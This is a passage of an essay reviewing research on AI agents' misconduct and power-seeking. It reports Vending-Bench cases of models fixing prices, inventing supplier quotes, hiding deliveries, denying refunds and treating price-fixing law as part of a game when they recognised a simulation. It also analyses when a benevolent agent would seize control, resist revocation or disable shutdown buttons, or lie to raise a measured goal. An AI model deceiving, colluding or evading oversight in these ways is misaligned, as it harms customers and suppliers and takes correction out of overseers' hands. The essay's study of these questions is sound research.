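| | Win rate after training | Misleading before | Misleading after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
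| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Some of the relative changes sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Llama's 14 per cent rise in misleading sales pitches was from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. Qwen's social media result is serious by either measure, with disinformation rising from about 17 posts to about 49. El and Zou also count populist language as a harm, though they accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling. Populist language was already common and rose by two to three percentage points.

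After training, Llama's social media posts were both more popular and more accurate. Before training, Llama produced disinformation nearly five times as often as Qwen, but afterwards the two models' rates were similar. Rewarding popularity may therefore push a model towards the amount of disinformation its audience tolerates, rather than always increasing it, though two models are too few to establish this.

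The paper's summary presents a trade-off, such as a 6.3 per cent increase in sales for a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. But those two figures come from different training methods, and the corresponding figures for elections come from different models. Qwen made more misleading sales pitches after training, but its win rate rose by only half a point.

Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same share as the simulated customers. This confirms that the model became more persuasive, but doesn't show whether buyers would have felt cheated later. El and Zou did not repeat the check for elections or social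 media.

Misleading pitches can't explain most of the improvement in sales. GPT-4o classified 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama's pitches as misleading. Even if all of those won only because they were misleading, they would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from honest changes, such as better wording, so a developer could in principle remove the misleading pitches and keep most of the benefit. El and Zou suggest checking for misconduct during training, but warn that no set of checks would catch every kind.

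The size of the harm also depends on the audience. El and Zou ran a version in which they described the simulated people by facts such as age and income instead of by personality. Training improved average win rates in sales and elections at least as much as before, and misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased. However, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, another harm they measured, fell slightly.

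Neither audience could check a claim against the facts. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Unlike a simulated customer, a real one would receive the case and could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that people who can punish made-up claims might reduce them, so their point is strongest for claims that people can rarely check, such as a candidate's account of an opponent.

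The judge, GPT-4o, was also fallible, though probably not badly so. Its verdicts matched human ones on 88 of the 100 messages El and Zou checked.

### A year of running vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, examines what models do when told only to succeed. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. Its instructions make its final bank balance the only measure of its performance.

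In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, send payments and trade, but each is scored separately, so they have the same opportunity to fix prices as the pricing agents in simpler markets.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, according to Claude World. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the agent sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. It also told a supplier that it had lower quotes from other distributors, but Inc. reported that it had made them up. In its review of the year, the agent listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

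The conduct of the next Claude models improved and then worsened. Opus 4.7 also lied to suppliers and denied refunds. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and that the testers found none of its predecessors' other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported worse conduct from Claude Fable 5, which invented a competing quote and was the only one of three models in its Arena games to propose a cartel. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

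In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at selling drinks. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, all three bought the drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

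Claude Opus 5 averaged a balance of $11,182 when it ran a vending machine alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both mistakenly present that figure as a winning result against other models. In the Arena, where models do compete, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just described it as the least deceptive of its recent models.

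The September results were different. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded in their four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. But all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had paid its previous distributor about a fifth less for each item than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate deliveries.

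Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which avoids treating forgetfulness as deceit. However, the posts mostly give examples rather than rates, and four games or six solo runs are a small sample. They are better evidence of what these models can do than of how often they would do it.

### Does cheating pay?

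Lying can be profitable in this simulation. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent discount by claiming to be a loyal customer. Even so, the models that cheat most don't finish with the most money.

| Model | Average balance when alone | Reported conduct, alone or in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
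| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Broke a price agreement it had proposed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
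| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in direct competition without lying, although it earned less when each model worked alone. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that it won with clean tactics. Altman had an interest in the comparison because he runs OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs also cites GPT-5.5 as a model that scored well without misconduct.

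Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but most of the reasons Andon Labs gives for the lower earnings have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 for a worthless membership in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty and charged more than its competitors even after sales had stopped. It also did better when the testers reduced how much it could reason, probably because it forgot less of what had happened.

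Poor negotiation is the exception. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and was willing to lie to them. Honesty may explain some of that difference. Measuring how much would require running the same model with and without an instruction to be honest, because different models also differ in skill.

The evidence so far suggests that honesty lowers profit but that skill matters more, which is moderately good news for anyone who wants successful agents to behave well. It would be better news if the market rewarded honesty, but here suppliers can't check whether a quote is false, and a customer who doesn't get a refund can't warn the next one. A vending business that treated people this way for several years might do worse.

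The bank balance also doesn't measure how the conduct affects everyone else. If a supplier sells a soda for $1.00 instead of $1.35 because of a lie, 35 cents moves from one business to another and the total stays the same. Refusing a refund also moves money, away from a customer who deserved it. A cartel lowers the total, because some people stop buying at the higher price. Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent after agreeing to fix them. Judged by the effect on the total, Opus 5.5 did less harm by lying to suppliers than it would have by fixing prices honestly with its rivals.

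Breaking a cartel can help people. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut it, which betrayed its competitors but saved customers a cent. A count of broken promises would include the betrayal but miss the benefit to customers.

### Profit, rank and control

Vending-Bench mainly tests profit-seeking. Its instructions mention money but not rivals, so a model that followed them perfectly would give no weight to how it ranks against them. In CoopEval, where the instructions were similar, models almost never gave competitiveness as a reason for their moves.

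Profit alone can explain Sol's betrayal, without any aim to finish first. If three machines share 300 sales equally at $2.15 and pay $1.50 a bottle, each earns $65. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and takes all the sales, it earns $192. Andon Labs says that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the cut was profitable. A model that wanted to finish first would have made the same cut.

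To distinguish seeking profit from seeking rank, a test could, for example, let an agent spend $100 to make a competitor lose $300, with no effect on the agent's own later sales. An agent seeking profit would refuse, while one seeking rank would accept. None of the reported incidents distinguishes the two aims this clearly. Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers, but this could also have raised its own profits by forcing those competitors to charge more.

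A clearer example of control as a means came when Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor with stock to influence the competitor's prices. Andon Labs reports that it wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Nobody had told it to seek control. It worked out for itself that control would serve its goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. The plan resembles the ferry company's purchase of the pier, since a competitor that depends on Fable 5 for stock can no longer offer customers a real alternative.

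Given the same instructions to make as much money as possible, the models behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra never lied, Opus 5.5 lied but refused to collude, and Opus 5 lied and colluded. So the instructions alone don't determine whether a model will lie or collude. That also depends on what the model learned before the contest, which its developers can influence.

### Agents told to value power

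Zhang and colleagues went further and told agents in a simulated community to want power itself, which kept the community's population low. They told these agents that strength decides who earns respect and who survives. They tested ten values this way, adding each one to the agents' instructions or removing it, and used GPT-5 to count seven kinds of behaviour in the simulation's records.

Violence was an effective way to get ahead in this community. Agents needed about one unit of resources a day to stay alive, and they could attack one another. Richer attackers were more likely to succeed, and a successful attack killed the victim and gave the attacker everything the victim owned. In one case, an agent demanded resources from another and attacked it after it refused.

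Valuing power correlated strongly with betrayal and deception (0.87 for each, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but also with cooperation (0.67). These behaviours can occur together because an agent that wants to dominate some of its neighbours needs help from others. One power-seeking agent, for example, combined attacks with defensive alliances and misleading messages. Cooperative acts are therefore a poor measure of collective welfare unless one also considers whom the cooperation is against.

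Cooperation fell relative to betrayal as more members of a community valued power. On a scale where 1 means only cooperation and 0 means only betrayal, communities' scores dropped from about 0.9 to 0.7. Messages also reached fewer of the agents. Output per agent rose, though this may be partly because fewer survivors shared the factories.

Results changed little when up to a quarter of the agents valued power, but the population deteriorated sharply once the share reached somewhere between half and three quarters. In the earlier network experiment, however, five hostile agents among 104 reduced cooperation, which suggests that a small minority can have a noticeable effect in other settings.

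Making agents reject power also left the community more fragile. Zhang and colleagues estimated how far the population could fall from its stable level before it was likely to collapse. That margin dropped from 19 agents when none had instructions about values to about 11 when half rejected power. In the records, some agents enforced equality so strictly that nobody had much reason to expand production or add new members. Removing concern for others' welfare cut the margin further, to about 5.

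This fits the earlier distinction between wanting to coerce others and wanting to take responsibility for a group. Agents instructed to reject power were told to avoid all hierarchy, which may have discouraged leadership as well as domination. A more precise instruction, such as to organise production without attacking anyone, might have worked better.

The study has limitations. The researchers deliberately made resources scarce, so cooperation mattered more for survival than it would in a richer community. Most of the agents were copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, though the main patterns also appeared with a Mistral model. GPT-5, which did the annotation, may share some of GPT-4o's blind spots. The researchers checked 30 of its annotations by hand and found no errors, but they advise treating the counts as descriptions of behaviour, not proof of the agents' intent.

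### When the model knows it is a simulation

All the evidence of misconduct comes from simulations, and TechRepublic rightly cautions that Opus 5 might behave differently in a live business. Test subjects may behave better when they know they are being watched, but language models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and suggests that this made price-fixing easier to justify because no real customer would pay the higher price.

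In one run, Opus 4.8 reasoned about whether anyone would report it for collusion. It noted that the simulation let competitors exchange messages and that nothing listed price coordination as an offence, then agreed to the cartel. In another case, it turned down a similar deal because it considered collusion "risky and probably against the rules".

In these decisions, models treat the law against price-fixing as a feature of the game. A model that reasons this way might behave better in a real business, where the law applies and the customers are real. But it might behave the same way if it mistook the business for another test. Models may find it harder to tell the two apart as simulations become more realistic.

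Why a model behaves well also matters. When Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, its written reasoning usually seemed to focus on avoiding the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, more often cited ethics and wrote that integrity mattered more than the short-term gains from collusion. Written reasoning doesn't perfectly show why a model acts, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

The two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as a penalty is likely. But an agent that keeps its promises only because someone might punish it would have no reason to keep them if it became able to avoid the penalty, as the ferry company could once it owned the pier. Vending-Bench ends after a year, before any of its winners reaches that position.

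## Whether a benevolent goal gives reason to seek power

Claude Fable 5 had instructions to make money and worked out that controlling a competitor's supplies would help. An agent whose only aim was other people's welfare might reason the same way. Even with no desire for rank or control for their own sake, it would find hospitals, harvests and flood defences easier to improve with more money and authority.

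This is instrumental convergence again, applied to a good goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to switch it off, like Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot, and would also gather resources and copy itself onto other machines. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the point to a wide range of goals. For a benevolent agent, the argument runs as follows:

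1. An agent can achieve most goals more fully if it has more resources and options, and can achieve very little once someone has switched it off.
2. Improving people's welfare is one of those goals.
3. A capable agent that pursues welfare therefore has reason to gain power and keep it.

The conclusion is modest, because other reasons may outweigh this one. Most of the formal work concerns the first premise.

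### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known proof in 2021. Its basic idea can be shown with two doors. Behind one door is a single outcome, and behind the other the agent can choose between two. If nothing is known about how the agent ranks the three outcomes, there is a two-in-three chance that its favourite is behind the second door. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that collect rewards as they move through a network of states. They showed that in suitably symmetrical environments, under most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, the agent does best by keeping its options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so under most arrangements the agent also does best by avoiding it.

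In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much counting options in this way can show. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents will go there. That seems absurd, because no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting. If so, the number of options is also a poor guide to how an agent will treat shutdown.

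Counting also treats every rearrangement of an agent's values as equally relevant. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse is equally possible in theory, but someone with an ordinary upbringing is very unlikely to end up with those values. A benevolent agent likewise has a particular goal, so a theorem about most goals does not determine what that agent will do.

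In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, then every agent that maximises expected value and prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, benevolent or not, and will even accept a small enough risk to get there. All-purpose resources such as money come close to extending the range in this way.

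Few real choices are so simple, because gaining one kind of power often means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible futures. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

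An agent that wants only to avoid one future prefers the power to rule a future out, because this raises its chance of a good result from five sixths to certainty. If it cares about bringing about only one future, it prefers the power to promote that future, which raises its chance from a third to a half. A benevolent agent could be either kind. One that mainly wants to prevent famine has reason to seek the power to rule famine out, and can leave other decisions to people. But if it believes that only one plan will make people happy, it has reason to seek the power to promote that plan.

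Tarsney predicts power-seeking more confidently when near-absolute power is within reach. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better than being able to bring about any outcome, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Even then, an agent may not seek power if its prospects are already good or if the attempt would greatly set back its goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous.

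### From useful to best

Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim, though it could still be true.

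Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which Thorstad takes as evidence that AI systems can weigh such considerations. However, a model's answer is weak evidence of how it would act with real power and a goal to reach.

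An agent that cares only about total welfare has no objection to robbery in itself, but it does count the victim's loss. By its own standard, then, whether it should seize power depends on whether the gains exceed the losses. Suppose such an agent runs half the reservoirs in a dry valley and a council of farmers runs the rest. Poor coordination wastes water, so the valley's total welfare over the next ten years will be 100. The agent could raise this to 130 if it ran every reservoir, so having that power would be useful.

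But if the agent takes the reservoirs, there is a 30 per cent chance that the farmers resist. A fight lowers the valley's welfare by 60, and each side is equally likely to win. Welfare is then 70 if the agent wins and 40 if it loses, for an average of 55. The expected welfare from seizing control is therefore 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 55, or 107.5, which is better than doing nothing. However, the agent could instead offer the council a shared schedule for releasing water, which would bring welfare to 120 without a fight. If the talks fail, welfare is 100, so bargaining is the better choice if its chance of success is above 37.5 per cent.

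The benevolent agent has an added reason to avoid a fight, because it counts the farmers' losses as well as its own. But it also counts everyone's gains, so a large enough benefit could make even a destructive fight seem worthwhile.

The agent's strength also changes the calculation. If it becomes powerful enough to cut the chance of resistance to 5 per cent, seizing control is worth 126.25, more than the deal. Seizing control becomes the better option once that chance falls below about 13 per cent. A strong enough agent will therefore stop bargaining, even with the same goal. Plans to take a decisive lead in order to do good depend on a similar calculation.

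### Power that others can take back

The council could also let the agent run all the reservoirs, on condition that the farmers can take theirs back at any time. This would give the agent almost as much control as seizing the reservoirs would, but without a fight, and the farmers could still correct it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent will see this condition as a drawback if it is certain of its goal and doesn't expect its overseers to help correct mistakes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the council takes back the reservoirs for a bad reason and welfare returns to 100. Expected welfare is then 127 instead of 130, so the agent has some reason to make its control permanent.

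An agent that doubts its own judgment has reason to prefer revocable control. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its plan is a mistake that would reduce welfare to 60, and that the council would notice in time to restore welfare to 100. Expected welfare is then 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 60, or 116, under permanent control, and 0.8 × 127 + 0.2 × 100, or 121.6, under revocable control. With these numbers, the agent should want the council to keep the power to revoke its control whenever it puts the chance of such a mistake above about 7 per cent.

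This depends on the council being good at spotting mistakes. If the farmers can no longer follow what the agent is doing, their right to take back the reservoirs is worth less to everyone. Clark also points out that an agent can leave such a right formally intact but prevent its use, for example by influencing its holders or becoming indispensable. Granted power can then become as hard to remove as seized power.

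### When people's own say is part of their welfare

Clark observes that a correctly specified welfare goal gives an agent no reason to destroy the people whose welfare it values, since that would defeat the goal. But the goal may still allow the agent to rule them. If welfare consists only of pleasant experiences, the agent loses nothing by making every decision for people, as long as they feel just as good afterwards.

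On other theories of welfare, taking control reduces welfare directly, whatever the agent does with that control afterwards. Amartya Sen counts the options a person can really exercise as part of how well her life is going. Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's own environment, and James Griffin gives weight to desires that nobody has manipulated.

Suppose running their own reservoirs is worth 20 to the farmers. If the agent seizes control and nobody resists, the valley still gets 130 from the water but loses 20 because the farmers no longer run the reservoirs. The total is 110, lower than the 120 from bargaining. The agent cannot avoid this loss by managing the water well. The farmers would lose less if the agent's control were revocable, since they would keep the final decision.

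A large enough benefit could still outweigh the loss. If full control raised the value of the water to 160, the total would be 140 and the agent would take over. A designer could rule this out only by treating people's say as a limit instead of one more item in the sum.

Clark thinks that including autonomy in welfare may not be enough to protect oversight unless it includes the autonomy of everyone governed. Suppose an agent manipulates ten officials who oversee it on behalf of a million residents. If only the officials are worse off, the harm is tiny compared with the whole population's welfare. But if, as neorepublicans would argue, living under power they can't hold to account makes every resident worse off, the harm grows with the population.

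### An AI that maximises human power

If people's control over their lives matters this much, a designer could make it the AI's goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose doing so without having the AI guess what anyone currently wants. The AI considers many goals a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one, allowing for habits, mistakes and other people's behaviour. With the settings Heitzig and Potham use, a person's power is

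power = log₂ of the sum of (chance of achieving each goal)²

Suppose a woman might want to visit any of four towns. If she can reliably reach whichever she chooses, the squares of her chances sum to 4 and her power is 2 bits, equal to two free yes-or-no choices. If her bus breaks down half the time, each chance is a half, the squares sum to 1 and her power is 0. Squaring the chances gives the AI a reason to make her options reliable as well as numerous.

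To combine different people's power, the AI divides one by each person's sum, adds the results, and tries to keep the total low. For two people with two reliable options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain to the other can bring the total back down to 1. A further adjustment discourages large sacrifices of power now for more power later. The AI also maximises only "softly", meaning it chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if their measure has missed something important.

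The idea was tested in a small grid world with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without knowing where the human wanted to go. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour, but with only one human, the test could not show how the robot would divide power between people.

An assistant can harm people who are left out of the measure it maximises. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in grids that also contained a bystander. They measured each person's empowerment, or how much that person's actions affect what happens next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the grids, depending on what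 the assistant could do.

Some assistants blocked the bystander's path, and others left a trapped bystander in a corner because freeing it would not help the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box that trapped it, so the measure counts neglect as well as interference. Assistants that instead inferred the user's goal did more damage when they could freeze the bystander, reducing its empowerment in 96 per cent of grids. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance.

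They also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. Of the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user, whom the assistant was supposed to serve, reached fewer goals.

Heitzig and Potham's goal already includes everyone, yet they list several side effects. An AI doing research may make discoveries that it can use but people can't understand, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. It may also deceive them. In one example, two people each decide whether to cooperate, and each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If both know what to expect, one defects and is certain to succeed, while the other cooperates and has a one-in-three chance of success. If the AI convinces each of them that the other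 will defect, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance.

This lie increases both the total and the worse-off person's chances, so the AI has reason to tell it. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for making people's expectations less accurate.

The AI may also interfere with attempts to stop it. In most of the calculated cases, it enables a pause button but not a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed AI can't help anyone. It disables both if people would have very little power without it. In one calculation, this happens when people have the equivalent of about 100 reliable options with the AI's help and only about one without it. People who depend heavily on such an AI could therefore have the hardest time stopping it.

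Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. That defence works only if the measure captures everything that matters about power. It seems not to, because in the example of the lie the two people gain better chances but lose the ability to make an informed choice.

### When everyone else responds

All these calculations assume that the agent can predict what its control will achieve. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that optimises alone among other intelligent actors often undermines itself, because the others adapt to what it does. In the paper's example, competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people are unable to eat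 out that evening even though fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

The same thing could happen in the valley. The welfare estimate of 130 came from records of farmers who still ran half the reservoirs. If the agent takes over and allots water according to past use, each farmer has reason to use more this year to get more next year. If this waste reduces welfare from 130 to 115, seizing control is worse than the deal even when nobody resists.

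Trivedi and colleagues give a formal condition for this. Improving a system on past data affects its later performance both directly and indirectly, through how other people respond. If those responses harm performance enough, the system does worse in use even as it improves on past data. The proof assumes the responses are harmful, so it shows how optimisation can make a system perform worse, but not how often this happens. People may also adapt in helpful ways, as when farmers plant crops that suit a reliable water schedule.

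A more capable agent might try to predict the responses. Trivedi and colleagues reply that no past data can show how people will react to a system that has never existed, that people also react to the predictions themselves, and that the possible combinations soon become too many to model. Even with perfect predictions, they add, the agent would lack legitimacy if the people affected could not challenge its decisions. People who regard an arrangement as illegitimate tend to resist it, work around it or withdraw.

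One objection is that a single well-aligned system would be safer than many systems that might race or collude. Trivedi and colleagues answer that a single system would still have to deal with people and institutions that respond to it, and that if its alignment were slightly wrong, nothing else could compensate for the error.

Their argument is strongest when other people can respond. An agent with near-absolute power might prevent the farmers from wasting water, evading its rules or leaving. But it would also lose a source of information, because the farmers could no longer show that a plan is bad by refusing it.

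## Rulers who gain when their group prospers

The agent in the valley wanted the farmers to do well, but even a ruler who cares only about himself may repair their canals if he lives on a share of their harvest. This argument assumes very little goodwill, and it applies to agents that have already won. However, it also assumes that the ruler needs something from the people he rules, and AI may remove that need.

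### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of China, most people in the territory of the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought, although he took their money too. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect to lose everything produce little, which soon leaves little to steal. A "stationary bandit" who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can take part of every harvest, which brings him more in the long run. He also gains by preventing murder and by paying for anything that raises the harvest enough to leave him better off. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle rather than a wolf hunting its prey.

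How much the ruler spends on public goods depends on his stake, the share of any extra national income that reaches him. If he gets a third of it, he will keep spending until the last unit spent adds only three units to the country's income.

Suppose output is 20√G, where G is spending on public goods such as canals and courts. One more unit of spending raises output by about 10/√G. The country as a whole gains from more spending until that figure falls to 1, at G = 100. A ruler who takes half of output stops adding spending when the figure falls to 2, at G = 25. A roving bandit spends nothing, and his victims have no reason to invest in anything he could take.

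| Who decides | Stake | Public spending | Output | Output minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everyone's income | 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Ruler who takes half | 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Roving bandit | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selfish ruler achieves three quarters of the best possible result. His subjects keep 50, and he has 25 left after paying for the canals. He takes no more than half because people work less when they keep less, and the example assumes that any higher rate would reduce his revenue.

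A ruler with a smaller stake can be worse for everyone. If he could take only a tenth of output, he would spend 1 on public goods, and his subjects would keep 18 instead of 50. Olson makes the same point about lobbies in democracies. A group that earns 1 per cent of a country's income has reason to keep seeking favours until the cost to society reaches a hundred times the group's gain.

Voters usually have a larger stake than a ruler. Suppose a majority that earns 60 per cent of all after-tax income controls the same taxes. It gets half of any extra output as tax and 60 per cent of the other half as earnings, so its stake is 80 per cent. It would spend 64 on public goods, leaving 96. It would also want lower taxes than the ruler, because taxes reduce its own earnings. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that such a majority always redistributes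 less to itself than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of income, it redistributes nothing.

### Rulers who don't expect to last

The stationary bandit treats his subjects well only if he expects to stay. If he expects to lose power soon enough, he behaves like a roving bandit and takes what he can. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to reign for twenty years will collect 200 if he leaves the mill with its owner. If he expects to fall within five years, he would collect at most 50, so he does better by seizing the mill.

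An autocrat can promise not to seize the mill, but no court can make him keep his word. People therefore invest less even under a patient ruler, who might become desperate or die without an heir. According to Olson, this gave subjects a selfish reason to wish the king a long life and to accept his son as the next king, however untalented. Olson adds that there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts.

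Rulers may also want things other than revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the ruler much like a profit-maximising firm, and that Stalin and Mao did not behave that way. Olson himself thinks autocrats do most of their damage in pursuit of military power, prestige and territory.

When a ruler wants to outrank others, the effect on his subjects depends on whom he wants to outrank. Suppose he maximizes his own income minus β times his subjects' income. His spending on public goods then falls from 25 to 25(1 − β)², which is 6.25 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 1. A ruler who wants only the largest lead over his own people would let the canals decay, because canals raise their income as much as they raise his tax revenue. But if he wants to be richer than a foreign king, he still spends 25, since that gives him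 the most revenue. His subjects keep their canals, although they may have to fight in his wars.

### When the ruler no longer needs people's work

Now suppose machines replace most human labour, so that the subjects produce only a tenth as much at any given level of public spending G, or 2√G. The ruler cuts public spending from 25 to 0.25, and his subjects' income falls from 50 to 0.5. If he had kept spending at 25, their income would have been 5, so the cut leaves them with 90% less than they would otherwise have had.

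Taxes on the machines' output don't change this calculation. They might bring in 1,000, but the ruler has no reason to spend any of it on canals that only his subjects use. He would still build power stations for the machines. His subjects are now worth 0.25 to him after expenses, so he would be better off without them if keeping order among them cost more than that, or if he could put a data centre on their land.

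In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something like this could happen to whole societies without any AI system trying to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without them. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who could refuse his orders. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

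Competition makes the process hard to stop, because companies and states that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that redistribution would be enough. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money, but they rely for it on a state that no longer needs them. In the example, the ruler could give his subjects 100 of his 1,000, twice what they had before the machines came, but they could do nothing if he stopped.

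Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future to states that live on oil. They cite research on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014 and a single autocrat in power since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand over the same period. So a ruler who doesn't need taxes from his people may neglect them, but not always.

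Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests Gulf monarchies built welfare states where they faced credible threats of revolt. The rulers didn't need their people's labour, but mistreating them was dangerous. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect people once rulers had AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. They put more hope in strong institutions, as in Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found oil.

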